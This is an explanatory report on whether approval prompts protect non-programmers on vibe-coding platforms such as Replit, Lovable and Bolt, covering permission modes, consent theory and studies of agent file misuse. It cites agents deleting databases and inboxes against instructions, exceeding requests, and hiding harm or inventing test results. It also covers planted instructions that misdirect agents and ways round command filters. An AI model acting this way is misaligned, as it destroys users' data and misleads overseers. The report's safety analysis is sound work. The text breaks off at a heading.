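# Do approval prompts protect people who cannot program on vibe-coding platforms?

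## Who uses these platforms and what they are asked to approve

Vibe coding is the practice of making software by describing it to a language model in ordinary language and running the resulting code after reading little or none of it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025, in a post about weekend projects in which he accepted every change the model made and had stopped reading the details. Karpathy is a programmer, but vibe-coding platforms are sold at least partly to people who cannot program. These users type a request, the platform builds an app with a database and user accounts, and they can usually publish it from the same page.

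Vibe-coding platforms build software with an agent, a language model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and calling other services. Some agents pause before an action and show an approval prompt, a message asking the operator (the person directing the agent) to allow or refuse it. Developers can read the command in the prompt, so they can at least in principle use it as a safety check. This report is about operators who cannot program and may not understand the command at all. Whether their decision protects anyone depends first on what they are asked to approve and when, and products differ a lot on both.

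### How an agent works

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the operator's request and a description of the available tools, then writes out one action, such as opening a file. Ordinary software around the model carries out the action and returns the result as text, including any error messages. The model uses that result to write the next action, and the loop continues until it writes a final answer instead. When an action needs approval, the software shows the operator a prompt and waits for an answer before carrying it out.

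One request can set off many turns of this loop. Lovable, a platform that builds and hosts web apps, lets its agent work on a single message for up to 10 hours, though the company says most messages finish well before that. In that time the agent can explore the project's code, change several files, read logs and fix errors it meets. If the agent needed approval before every action, the user would have to keep responding throughout a long run, which is probably one reason such platforms ask for approval of larger pieces of work or don't ask at all.

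When an agent does ask, the thing to approve often comes in a form that developers know from their own work. A shell command is a typed instruction to a computer's operating system or to a program on it. Lecture slides from UT Austin on agent authorization use the example `npm run db:push`. This starts whatever script the project stores under the name "db:push", typically one that changes the structure of a database to match the code. (The slides take the command from the July 2025 case in which an agent on the platform Replit erased a live database.)

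A database operation reads or changes stored information. An app's database keeps its users, orders or messages in tables, much like a spreadsheet, with a row for each record and a column for each detail. Many databases take instructions in a language called SQL. The statement `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;` removes the phone column from the table of customers, together with every phone number in it. Running it on a production database, which holds the live data of a running application, deletes real people's phone numbers.

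A diff is a line-by-line display of what a change adds to and removes from a file:

```
- if (user.isAdmin) showInvoices();
+ if (user) showInvoices();
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one. The change lets anyone who has signed in see the invoices, which only administrators could see before. The app runs without an error either way.

Tools for developers rely heavily on diffs. Open WebUI, which makes an interface for working with models and coding agents, tells its users that "supervision is mostly reading the diff". This is sensible advice, but it only helps people who can read one.

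### Whom the companies invite

Replit advertises its platform with the line "No code or technical knowledge required." The user describes the wanted result, and Replit's agent, called Agent, writes the code, sets up the infrastructure and configures the databases. StackBlitz markets Bolt, its website and app builder, to experienced developers as well as people who have "never written a line of code." It lists product managers, entrepreneurs, marketers, agencies and students among Bolt's users.

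Lovable makes a similar promise in a tutorial on building a customer-management tool, telling readers they "don't need to touch databases." The tool stores clients' email addresses, invoices and contracts, so an operator who completes the tutorial is responsible for other people's business records. Base44, another app builder, illustrates an instruction that changes stored data with "Give Emily a point for doing her homework," which sounds more like a request from a parent than from a software team.

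These are companies' descriptions of the customers they want. They show that the companies do not treat an inability to program as an obstacle to using the product, but not how many operators are unable to program. The share is presumably large on a platform that advertises this way, but neither Replit's introduction nor Bolt's gives a figure. Counting accounts would not produce one, since a developer with a side project and a shop owner with a booking page both build by typing requests. It is also hard to define who belongs in the category, because after a month on a platform somebody may well know what a table is and still be unable to read the statement that deletes one.

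The same situation arises outside app building. Anthropic's Claude desktop apps bring agents that run commands to people who do not work in software. Someone who asks a desktop agent to sort a folder of files may have to approve a shell command. Snowflake, which sells cloud databases to businesses, describes a comparable agent, CoCo, in *Permission modes*. CoCo's tools can touch the user's machine, code and Snowflake account. Notion, an office product for notes and shared tables, has an agent that edits pages and database rows.

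### The main modes

In an ask-before-acting mode, the agent must get approval before some or all of its actions. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety*, the settings page for its coding agent Agentforce Vibes, includes a strict version called "Ask every time", in which the agent pauses before every use of a tool, even to read a file. A looser setting, "Run safe defaults", allows read-only actions and a list of shell commands without approval, but the agent still asks before editing files or running other commands. Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes similar controls for its agent Vibe Code, with separate permissions for each tool and lists of shell commands to allow or deny. Such lists reduce the number of prompts, but whoever changes one has to know which commands are harmless.

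With plan approval, the agent describes a course of action and the operator approves it once, before work starts, instead of answering separate questions. With automated review, a separate model takes the operator's place and allows each action, blocks it or passes it on. Anthropic's October 2026 change of default in its Claude apps is an example of automated review.

The last mode has no approval prompts. Snowflake calls its version Bypass Approvals and warns users to turn it on only for trusted prompts, in trusted projects, and "when you understand what the agent is about to do", because the agent can make destructive changes without approval.

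Snowflake reserves unprompted action for people who understand what will happen, while the platforms that advertise to people with no technical knowledge make it the normal way to build. Part of this difference makes sense because CoCo can act on the user's own machine. A hosted platform keeps its agent inside a project on the company's systems, or in Bolt's case inside the browser, so a bad command can reach less. But the project may hold a business's live data, and a bad command can harm the people in that database regardless of whose computer it runs on.

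### When each product asks

The table compares the four app builders in their ordinary building modes with Snowflake's agent. It is based on the companies' documentation, which describes how the products should behave but not how operators answer approval prompts.

| Product | Code edits and commands | Database changes |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Agent builds directly; no prompt for each command | Free hand on the development copy; approval at publishing for the live database |
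| Lovable | Build mode edits directly; diffs appear afterwards | Additions go ahead by default; the agent refuses changes that could break the published app |
| Bolt | Build mode updates the code at every request | Bolt creates a database when the project needs one; no approval step |
| Base44 | Build mode acts at once | The AI edits stored data on request |
| Snowflake CoCo | The chosen mode decides when the agent pauses | The same modes cover Snowflake SQL |

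None of the four app builders describes a prompt before each shell command. Their operators instead give consent through the original request, a plan, a permission setting they may never have opened, or the decision to publish. Prompts that show a command with an approval button are found mainly in coding tools and desktop agents.

Plans are the most visible of these points, and they are optional on all four platforms. In Replit's Plan mode, the operator gets an ordered list of tasks and can revise it, cancel it, or approve it by clicking "Build here" or "Build in background". By default, background work waits for the operator to review and apply it, but a setting removes this step. Replit also often proposes a plan without being asked, and suggests that operators skip planning for small, well-defined fixes. Lovable lets the operator edit the written plan before approving it. Bolt's Plan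 Mode can read the project's database but cannot add, edit or delete data. Clicking "Implement this plan" switches the chat to Build Mode, which removes those limits. Base44's equivalent, Discuss, changes no code until the operator approves. Notion recommends planning first when its agent is about to update many database rows or when a request is ambiguous.

Lovable gives the operator three choices for each action on an app's backend, the part that stores data and runs work outside the visitor's browser: "Always allow", "Ask each time" and "Never allow". Most actions default to "Always allow". In an earlier edition of Lovable's documentation, these included changing the database's structure and access policies, adding data to its tables, and configuring how users sign in, though individual defaults may have changed since. Database changes affect live data because a Lovable project, its drafts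 and its published app all share a single database.

Lovable makes an important exception for some database changes. By default, its agent refuses to drop or rename a table or column, change a column's type, or add a required column without a default value. It gets the same result by adding to the database instead, for instance by creating a new column and copying the data into it, and leaves the old column in place. To allow direct changes, an operator has to find the permission named "Execute backward incompatible database migrations" and loosen it. If the permission is set to "Ask each time", Lovable shows the SQL and waits for approval.

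Switching from the default to "Ask each time" adds a check for most backend permissions, but for this one it replaces a refusal with the operator's opinion of an SQL statement. Someone who cannot read SQL is safer with the default but could easily conclude the opposite, because "Ask each time" sounds like the careful choice.

Some pauses are about money. While building, Lovable's agent stops when the cost of a message passes a set level, 20 credits by default, and shows the cost so far. The operator can continue, adjust the level, or have the agent wrap up. Replit also shows a confirmation prompt before a paid action starts. Operators with no technical knowledge can answer these prompts because anyone can judge a price, but the prompts don't show what the agent is doing to the data.

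Replit's most consequential approval prompt appears when the operator publishes an app. Each app has a development database for building and a production database for the published version. Replit's Agent can freely change the development database but cannot modify the production one, and for most apps it can only read a copy of the production data. Changes to the structure of the data reach the production database when the operator publishes. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test of the app on a temporary copy of the production database, and applies the changes once the operator approves. The prompt therefore appears rarely and when a lot is at stake, and the operator can check their own app running on the changed data instead of having to read code.

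The operator still has to understand the approval prompt. Suppose they asked Agent a few days earlier to call the "phone" field "mobile" instead. When they publish, Replit asks them to confirm that the change is a rename. If they do not confirm this, the live database loses the old column and the phone numbers in it.

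## What an approval must do to give control

Replit asks about the renamed "phone" column before any harm occurs, and the operator can test the app before answering. Many approval prompts offer much less than this, and people who argue for them usually overlook the difference. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval at the moment of action in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined, which include developer tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. They say it provides strong security guarantees because every sensitive action waits for explicit human consent, but they also complain that it turns users into "OK-button machines".

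Strictly, the software only guarantees that somebody clicked. Whether the click controlled anything depends on five conditions:

1. The prompt comes before the harm.
2. The operator attends to it.
3. The operator can tell what the action will do.
4. Refusing is a workable option.
5. The system enforces a refusal.

Each condition is necessary, so a prompt can meet four of them and still leave the operator with no say over the result.

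### Why each condition is necessary

To give control, an approval prompt must arrive before any damage is done. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to make an agent wait for approval before it deletes data or sends money. For actions listed as recoverable, the agent goes ahead, and the user gets a notification and a chance to undo. The guide lists sending an email as recoverable, which seems wrong because the recipient may read the email before the sender reads the notification.

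Attention matters because an operator who clicks without reading would click the same way whatever the prompt showed. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where oversight fails if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Coding agents dull attention by repetition instead. Wang and colleagues describe a single request to reorganise an app's login code setting off dozens of prompts.

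Reading a prompt carefully doesn't help if its wording doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 reports analysed in that paper. Sometimes the important fact isn't in the command or the file it runs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so to spot the problem the user would have to know what went into the file several steps earlier.

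Showing everything in an approval prompt does not help much. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026), which tested an oversight interface with 16 developers, argues that people need relevant information at the right time more than additional information.

An operator also needs something to do after saying no. If the agent stops and the operator can't think what to ask for instead, approving is the only way to get the app. Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, from real options that are merely unattractive, so on their account refusing is still a real option even when it is annoying. That seems right for an operator who recognises a disaster. But the more trouble refusing causes, the surer a person has to be before doing it, and someone who can't read the command is rarely sure. Refusing also has to be safe. With Replit's rename,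 an operator who cautiously declines to confirm and then publishes loses the phone numbers.

To enforce a user's refusal, the software that carries out the agent's actions has to block them. An instruction to the agent is only text for the model to read, which it may fail to follow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

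The block also has to cover the details of an action. Hossain and colleagues want the software to tie each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient that the reviewer saw, and to check again if any of these changes. Even then, the agent may reach the same result with a different command, because the model can continue from a refusal as it would from any other result. Operators also need a way to revoke an "always allow". *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found few that let users edit or revoke a permission, though most of the five commercial agents it also covers do.

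Sterz and colleagues give a similar list of conditions for human oversight in general: power over the outcome, sufficient knowledge, self-control and "fitting intentions". None of the five conditions above corresponds to fitting intentions. Most operators presumably want to keep their data, but they also want the app finished, and the data at risk may belong to their customers. They are roughly in the position of a hiring manager in one of the paper's examples, who must check an AI system for unfairness but is also responsible for inviting only the best candidates.

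### Control, notice and consent

Control here means the result depends on the operator's judgement of the action. If the action had been harmful, the operator would have refused it, and it would not have happened.

A similar idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where philosophers and diplomats ask what keeps a weapon under "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since that person's job may be to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, so that it would behave differently if these were different. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or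 uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

This person does not have to be the operator. Lovable's engineers presumably knew what dropping a column does when they made the agent refuse to do it by default. On this account, the default can keep that part of the platform under human control without an approval prompt.

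Asking the operator could make things worse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but leave decisions about its use to military commanders. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody both understands it and feels responsible for its use. A platform creates the same gap if its engineers know what a command can destroy but leave the decision to an operator who doesn't.

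An operator who is only notified of a change has less control than one who decides whether it happens. When Lovable shows diffs after its agent has edited the files, the operator learns what changed and may be able to reverse it, but did not decide to make the change.

People who consent, by contrast, waive a right of their own, so an act that would have wronged them no longer does. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argue that consent requires little understanding. People must know that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other person is asking for. A patient can consent to a blood draw knowing that it involves a needle in the arm and the removal of some blood. His consent is not valid if he thinks his doctor is an artist who wants to sketch his blood.

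Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, gives a stricter account, on which consent is invalid when it results from the other party's failure to put the person in a good enough position to choose. An example is a physician who doesn't tell a patient that removing his prostate causes sterility. Under either account, consent determines whether an act wrongs the person who agreed to it. It doesn't make the act safe, and an operator's consent can't waive the rights of the customers whose phone numbers are in the database.

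Feeling in control doesn't mean that an approval meets these requirements. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier study of an interface that helped people find errors in agents' records faster but also raised their false confidence. Lovable's default refusal, by contrast, protects operators who don't feel in control because they have never heard of it.

### Two rates, and why one is not enough

Researchers can measure whether a reviewer's answers depend on the actions if they already know which actions are harmful. The catch rate is the share of harmful or unrequested actions that a reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless, needed actions they refuse. A study needs both because, as Hossain and colleagues point out, an interface can reduce unsafe approvals by making people reject everything. Yan similarly measures the overreach that participants blocked and the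 required actions that still went through.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. The numbers in this table are invented, and the random reviewers' results are averages.

| Invented reviewer | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Harmful actions approved | All actions approved | Harmful share of approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
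| Refuses one in five at random | 20% | 20% | 40 | 800 | 5% |
| Refuses nine in ten at random | 90% | 90% | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Refuses whatever looks alarming | 10% | 30% | 45 | 710 | 6.3% |
| Tells them apart fairly well | 80% | 10% | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |

A high catch rate alone does not show that a reviewer can tell harmful actions from safe ones. A reviewer who refuses nine requests in ten at random catches 90% of the harmful ones, but the approved actions are, on average, as dangerous as the ones the agent proposed. Fewer harmful actions go through only because the agent does less of everything, and the operator could get the same protection by using the agent a tenth as often.

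This holds for any pair of equal rates. If *p* is the harmful share of requests, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false refusal rate, the harmful share of approved actions is

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

When *c* equals *f* and the reviewer approves at least one action, the factor (1 − *c*) cancels and leaves *p*. Refusing everything can still be sensible if one harmful action would be ruinous, but that means deciding to stop using the agent, which doesn't require reading any prompts.

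A reviewer who refuses whatever looks alarming does worse on this measure than no reviewer at all, which is a real worry for operators who can't read commands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. Similarly, an operator who refuses every command containing "delete" would block a harmless clear-out of temporary files and let `npm run db:push` through.

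People sometimes do better than this. In Hossain and colleagues' study, participants shown an ordinary prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests and about 8% of benign ones. However, they were volunteers judging scenarios about email, documents and purchasing, which are much easier to follow than shell commands.

### Surgery, car repairs and a contract in a foreign language

Operators need to be able to tell what an action will do, but they don't need to understand it fully. People often approve things they only partly understand. A patient who agrees to have a gallbladder removed can't judge where the surgeon should cut, but can know which organ will come out, what the main risks are and what is likely to happen without the operation. This is enough to decide whether to have it. Similarly, an operator doesn't need to read SQL if the prompt includes a plain description such as "This deletes every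 customer's phone number."

The patient gets this knowledge because the surgeon has a duty to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a physician's duty to explain again after discovering that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk. It also treats an explanation in obscure Latin as a kind of deceit when the doctor foresees that it will hamper understanding, even if the doctor only meant to impress. To most operators, a shell command is at least as obscure as the Latin, and an ordinary approval prompt cannot detect when they have misunderstood it.

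The surgeon's duties also protect the patient before the patient is asked to consent. A conscientious surgeon proposes only operations that seem worth doing, so the patient's catch rate matters much less. During the operation, the surgeon can stop if something unexpected turns up, and knows that a court may later examine what happened. The surgeon therefore meets the tracing condition, which requires a person who understands what is being done and knows they are answerable for it. When an agent asks to run a command, there is usually no such person, because nobody has looked at the command before the operator sees it.

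Medicine also treats consent and refusal differently. If a patient refuses a beneficial operation because of a simple factual mistake, doctors still may not force it on him. A similar rule seems right for operators. The system should enforce a refusal even if the operator can't give a reason, but an uninformed approval is no evidence that the action is safe.

The next two cases are thought experiments and do not depend on the law. A car owner who authorises a brake repair may not know what a caliper is, but does know the price and that the brakes should work afterwards, and can ask another garage for its opinion. The owner therefore controls the spending and whether to have the repair, while the mechanic decides how to do it. The owner has less control once the wheels are off, because refusing then means leaving without a working car. An operator halfway through a large change to an app may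 be similarly stuck. If the mechanic asked permission for each step, starting with "May I open the bleed valve?", the owner would say yes every time and have no more control than before.

Someone who signs a contract in a language they can't read meets most of the five conditions. They sign before any harm occurs, they are paying attention, and they can refuse, knowing that the other party will accept the refusal. They lack only an understanding of the terms, so they have no control over what they are agreeing to. If they think the contract is a lease and it is a sale, then on Millum and Bromwich's account they also haven't validly consented.

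An operator who can't read a command needs an explanation of it, ideally from a source independent of the agent. If the agent has misread the request or followed planted instructions, its explanation of its own command may well contain the same error. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues build their description of a pending action from a separate record of events and never from the agent's own account.

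### What a pause can do for an operator who understands nothing

Even an operator who understands nothing in a prompt can recognise that they don't understand it, and use the pause to stop, ask a question or call a programmer. They also know better than anyone what they asked for. Someone who requested a green button and sees a prompt about the customers table has a reason to stop, even without reading any SQL. Noticing such mismatches could raise the catch rate well above the false refusal rate.

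The understanding condition is met if the operator can find out what the action will do before answering, with help if necessary, so the prompt has to wait as long as this takes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that when a user doesn't respond in time, the system might send another notification, abort, or "proceed with safe default". If the operator is still waiting for a friend to explain the action, a default is safe only if it does not carry out the action.

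Few friends will look at dozens of prompts in an afternoon, so the operator has to choose which ones to pass on, and choosing well takes some of the understanding the operator lacks. In the invented example, suppose the operator shows a random fifth of the requests to a friend who never makes a mistake, and approves the rest. The friend catches 10 of the 50 harmful actions, and the harmful share of approved actions falls only from 5% to about 4%. The pause helps much more when prompts are rare and the stakes are obvious, as when Replit asks about a live database.

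In medical research on anonymised health records, the main risk is a data breach, and few patients can assess how likely one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that informed consent might be an "ineffective, unhelpful protection" there, and that patients need legal and technical safeguards instead. An operator with nobody to ask about a shell command may be just as unable to judge its risk, so an approval prompt may not protect them either.

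## Whether the operator can tell what a command will do

Before approving a shell command, an operator needs to know what it will change, and the command's text doesn't describe that. Programmers can often work out part of it from experience, but for some commands they can't tell either.

### Two commands and two readers

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces an approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file named foo, and Codex wrote a one-line script and asked to run it. The script begins with `set -e`, which makes it stop at the first error. It then checks that the file exists, and prints an error message and quits if it doesn't. Next, `sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo` makes the replacement. Finally, the script searches the file for both words to show the result on the screen.

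A programmer can see that only the `sed` part changes anything. The `-i` makes it overwrite the original file, the `g` makes it replace every "hello" on a line, and the two dots mean the file is in the folder above the current one. Someone who can't program would recognise the words from the request, but those words are surrounded by punctuation, "ERROR" and "exit 1".

The other example is `python3 setup.py`, the earlier command that runs whatever its file contains. A programmer knows that a file with this name usually installs or packages a project, but that it could do something else. The programmer can't tell from the prompt what will happen, but knows to open the file and read the code. An operator who can't program could open the file too, but wouldn't understand the code in it.

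| Prompt | What a programmer can infer | What a non-programmer can infer | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's one-line script | It replaces a word throughout one file, outside the current folder | It has something to do with the request, and perhaps with an error | One word changes, as the user asked |
| `python3 setup.py` | It runs a program that could do anything the user's account can do | It sets something up | Depends entirely on the file |

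An operator who judges by appearance would probably refuse the harmless script because it looks alarming, and approve the command that could do almost anything because it looks like a routine installation.

Codex's prompt also has an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which is probably tempting after a script like that. Choosing it approves every later command that starts with `sed -i`, on any file. That includes `sed -i d customers.csv`, which empties the file.

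Even programmers can't always tell what a command will do by opening the file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes an agent running `cargo build`, the standard command for building a program in the Rust language. The project uses a malicious package written by someone else, and the build triggers a hidden script in it that reads the user's SSH key, a secret file for logging in to other computers. The prompt shows only the build command. A programmer would have to inspect the code of every package the project uses to find the danger beforehand, and hardly anyone does that.

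Database operations are sometimes easier to read because SQL borrows English words. An operator might well guess what `DROP COLUMN phone` does. But `DELETE FROM orders WHERE created_at < '2026-01-01';` could remove three test orders or every sale a shop made before 2026, and even a programmer would have to look in the database to know which.

### What went wrong in 290 reports

These examples come from a study of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The researchers took 205 from GitHub issues, where people report faults in software projects, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described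 a weakness without showing any harm from it.

The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define the categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions. They sorted the causes by whether the model, the software around it or the user's review had contributed, and a report could have more than one cause.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model: wrong actions, ignored or lost instructions, planted instructions | 168 |
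| The surrounding software: failed safeguards, rigid permissions | 218 |
| The user's review | 105 |
| – actions approved automatically | 80 |
| – uninformative approval prompts | 31 |

In most of the 105 reports, the user had allowed actions without looking at each one, so a clearer prompt would have made no difference at that moment. The researchers argue that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. This is plausible, but the reports can't establish it because they have no comparison group whose prompts were clear.

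The 31 reports also don't show how often prompts mislead people. Nobody files a report about a prompt they understood and correctly refused, but an operator who approves a command without understanding it may never find out which command did the damage, and so can't report the prompt as a cause.

The researchers did not sort users by programming skill. Programmers probably wrote most of the reports, since so many come from GitHub. If so, the 31 cases mainly show prompts failing people who were more likely to understand them than operators who cannot program.

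Software makers also have trouble telling what a command will do. Many coding agents come with a filter, a set of rules that allows a command, blocks it or asks the user, based on the command's text. Codex has 120 such rules in about 4,700 lines of code. Filters that couldn't detect a command's effect were a factor in 52 of the 290 reports. A rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't cover `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python that deletes the same file. A command on the approved list can also do damage when run with certain options.

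A single character can also change what a command does. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, which holds their personal files. The shell treats "~" on its own as short for that directory, and the agent had not marked it as part of a file name.

### What the prompts show

Most approval prompts in current products give the operator very little information. Wang and colleagues found that the typical prompt is a raw command on a single line. They judge that technical users can assess such a prompt but non-technical users typically can't. They based this expert judgement on public documentation and did not test any users. The `setup.py` example suggests that they overestimate what technical users can assess.

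Some products show even less. ChatGPT's prompt for calling outside services and the default prompt in Manus, a general-purpose agent, give almost no context for the permission they request, which Wang and colleagues think leaves people guessing. This matters more because many ChatGPT users can't program. More informative formats include diffs, plans, and expandable summaries, but products mostly use diffs for file edits and plans for whole tasks, and show individual commands with nothing added.

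A few systems also explain the risk, including Google's Gemini CLI when it asks for wider permissions. This helps an operator see that a decision is serious. But a general warning that a command can overwrite files would apply equally to Codex's harmless script and the command that empties customers.csv. To tell them apart, an operator needs to know which file will change and what will be left in it.

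Exact details seem to help people who can follow them. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants whose prompt gave exact details, such as the file and the recipient, approved 43.3% of unsafe requests, compared with 55.0% for those who saw the ordinary prompt. They also scored higher on comprehension questions (67.9% compared with 57.1%). Only 20 people saw each version, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The details in these office tasks were mostly names, and adding `-i` and `../foo` to a prompt would help someone much less if they don't know what those mean.

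Phone companies had an easier version of this problem. Early Android phones showed a screen before installing an app, listing what the app wanted to access. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues published a study of these screens in 2012 which, according to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, found that few users paid attention to the screens or understood them. The study predates coding agents by a decade, and Android later moved many of these questions to the moment when an app needs access. Android's permissions came from a fixed list, so Google could work on the wording of each one and reuse it for every app. But no one can prepare an explanation of an agent's command in advance if the agent writes one that nobody has seen before.

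### What practitioners say they understand

If people who build software for a living struggle to follow their agents, operators are unlikely to do better. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. About nine in ten in each group had worked in IT for at least three years. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behave, 24.3% said they partly did, and only one person reported no understanding.

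The interviews were less reassuring than the survey, with almost half of the interviewees describing their understanding as partial or absent. One said they understood the output and "only observable things", and another knew the basics of machine learning but not what the coding tool was doing in the background. The survey offered fixed answers, so the results aren't directly comparable. Salerno and colleagues also point out that people usually overestimate their own understanding.

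In the same survey, 62.6% doubted that agents were doing what they claimed to be doing. Since 73.0% claimed full understanding, at least 41 of the 115 people must have given both answers. The two answers can be consistent, because someone who knows how agents work also knows that an agent can report finishing a task that it never finished. One interviewee had approved an action expecting one thing and got another.

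Practitioners deal with this doubt by checking the agent's work. In the survey, 73.9% said they reviewed its changes by hand, 67.0% looked at its logs or displayed reasoning, and 39.1% used another tool or agent. Much of this checking happens during or after the work, so even experts seem to rely more on inspecting the results than on predicting them from the approval prompt. These figures don't measure how carefully they read the prompts.

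Operators on a vibe-coding platform can't do most of this checking. They can look at the running app and notice that a button has disappeared. But they wouldn't notice the one-line change described earlier that let every signed-in user see the invoices, because the app looks the same as before to the administrator who tests it.

There is much less evidence about beginners. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports on people who had never used an AI agent. They generally managed the simple tasks they were given, but some misunderstood when and why they had to take over from the agent. Although the study wasn't about approving commands, it suggests that a newcomer may be unsure why an agent has paused, even before trying to read the prompt.

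### Asking the agent to explain

The agent could help the operator by explaining its command in plain language. For Codex's script, "This changes every 'hello' in the file to 'replaced'" would be enough. Language models are generally good at explaining short pieces of code, and doing so takes very little computation. But an agent that has made a mistake may repeat it in the explanation.

The causes reported in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* suggest that explanations could prevent a good deal of harm. In 76 of the reports, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50, the agent went too far. One was asked to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. If the agent had truthfully announced either of these actions beforehand, the operator could have seen that it didn't match the request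 and refused, without reading any code.

The agent's explanations would help much less in the 27 reports in which the agent used a tool incorrectly. The agent that deleted the home directory would presumably have explained that it was about to delete a file named "~". The operator would have had no reason to object, and the command would still have deleted the home directory. In another 21 reports, someone had planted instructions in material the agent was reading. An attacker who can get an agent to run a harmful command can probably also get it to describe the command as routine maintenance.

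An agent may also fail to detect what a command does. The same researchers set up 11 small projects in which an ordinary operation, such as running a code checker or cleaning up old files, secretly deleted or overwrote something important. Each project had at most 41 lines of code, and in three of them the harmful instructions were in a single readable script. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot each failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 projects. Codex prompted the user before going ahead, but the researchers didn't count this as a success because the prompt showed the command without its hidden effect.

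This test was harder on the agents than a request for an explanation would be, because the researchers told them to carry out the operation without asking what it would do. An agent asked that question might open the script. The models also date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. But in three of the projects the code was available only in compiled form, which even a programmer can't simply read.

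Knowing a command's effects didn't always help either. When the researchers ran Claude Code on their own file system, which showed the agent what each command had changed, it undid the damage in 8 of the 11 projects. In one of the other three, a setup script had overwritten the project's settings, and the agent concluded that the new content looked "safe and expected", which would have falsely reassured an operator.

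When something goes wrong, the operator often can't rely on the agent to mention it. Among the reports of harm or attacks where the agent's reaction is known, 68% describe an agent carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% the agent recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it made false claims, such as invented test results or recovery steps. These percentages come from cases that had already gone badly, so they don't measure how often agents' explanations are wrong in general.

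An operator could instead paste the command into a separate chatbot. This can help because the second model hasn't been exposed to the planted instructions or misinterpreted the request, and it would probably flag the bare tilde. But it has only the text of the command. The effect of `python3 setup.py` depends on what the file contains, so the operator still wouldn't learn what the command does. If the operator pastes in the file too, the second model can explain more, but it would also be exposed to any instructions planted in that file.

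Most of the evidence on whether explanations improve people's decisions comes from developers. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) found that developers looked for and read an agent's explanations after 39% of its responses, but the explanations didn't always contain enough detail for them. A developer can read the code when an explanation is too thin. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research on AI advice in general, which found that explanations could make people rely on the advice too much unless the explanations also made it easier to check. An operator who can't read a command has no easy way to check an explanation of it.

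No published experiment appears to test whether people who can't program make better decisions when a coding agent explains its own commands. Hossain and colleagues' study comes closest, but the descriptions of consequences it tested came from a separate monitor and were always correct. They say the next step should be to test whether people notice when summaries are deliberately wrong or incomplete.

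Such an experiment would matter a great deal for these operators. A cautious person who can't understand a command has a reason to stop and ask, and a fluent explanation removes that reason whether or not it is true. Some of the explanations in the experiment would have to be false, because otherwise the participants who believed whatever they read would get the best scores.

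## Whether people catch the dangerous request

Even a programmer who would recognise a dangerous command has to look at the approval prompt to catch it. The most direct evidence on whether people look comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement that includes an experiment on approval prompts. Its participants were apparently developers, so it bears only indirectly on people who cannot program.

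### One dangerous prompt among routine ones

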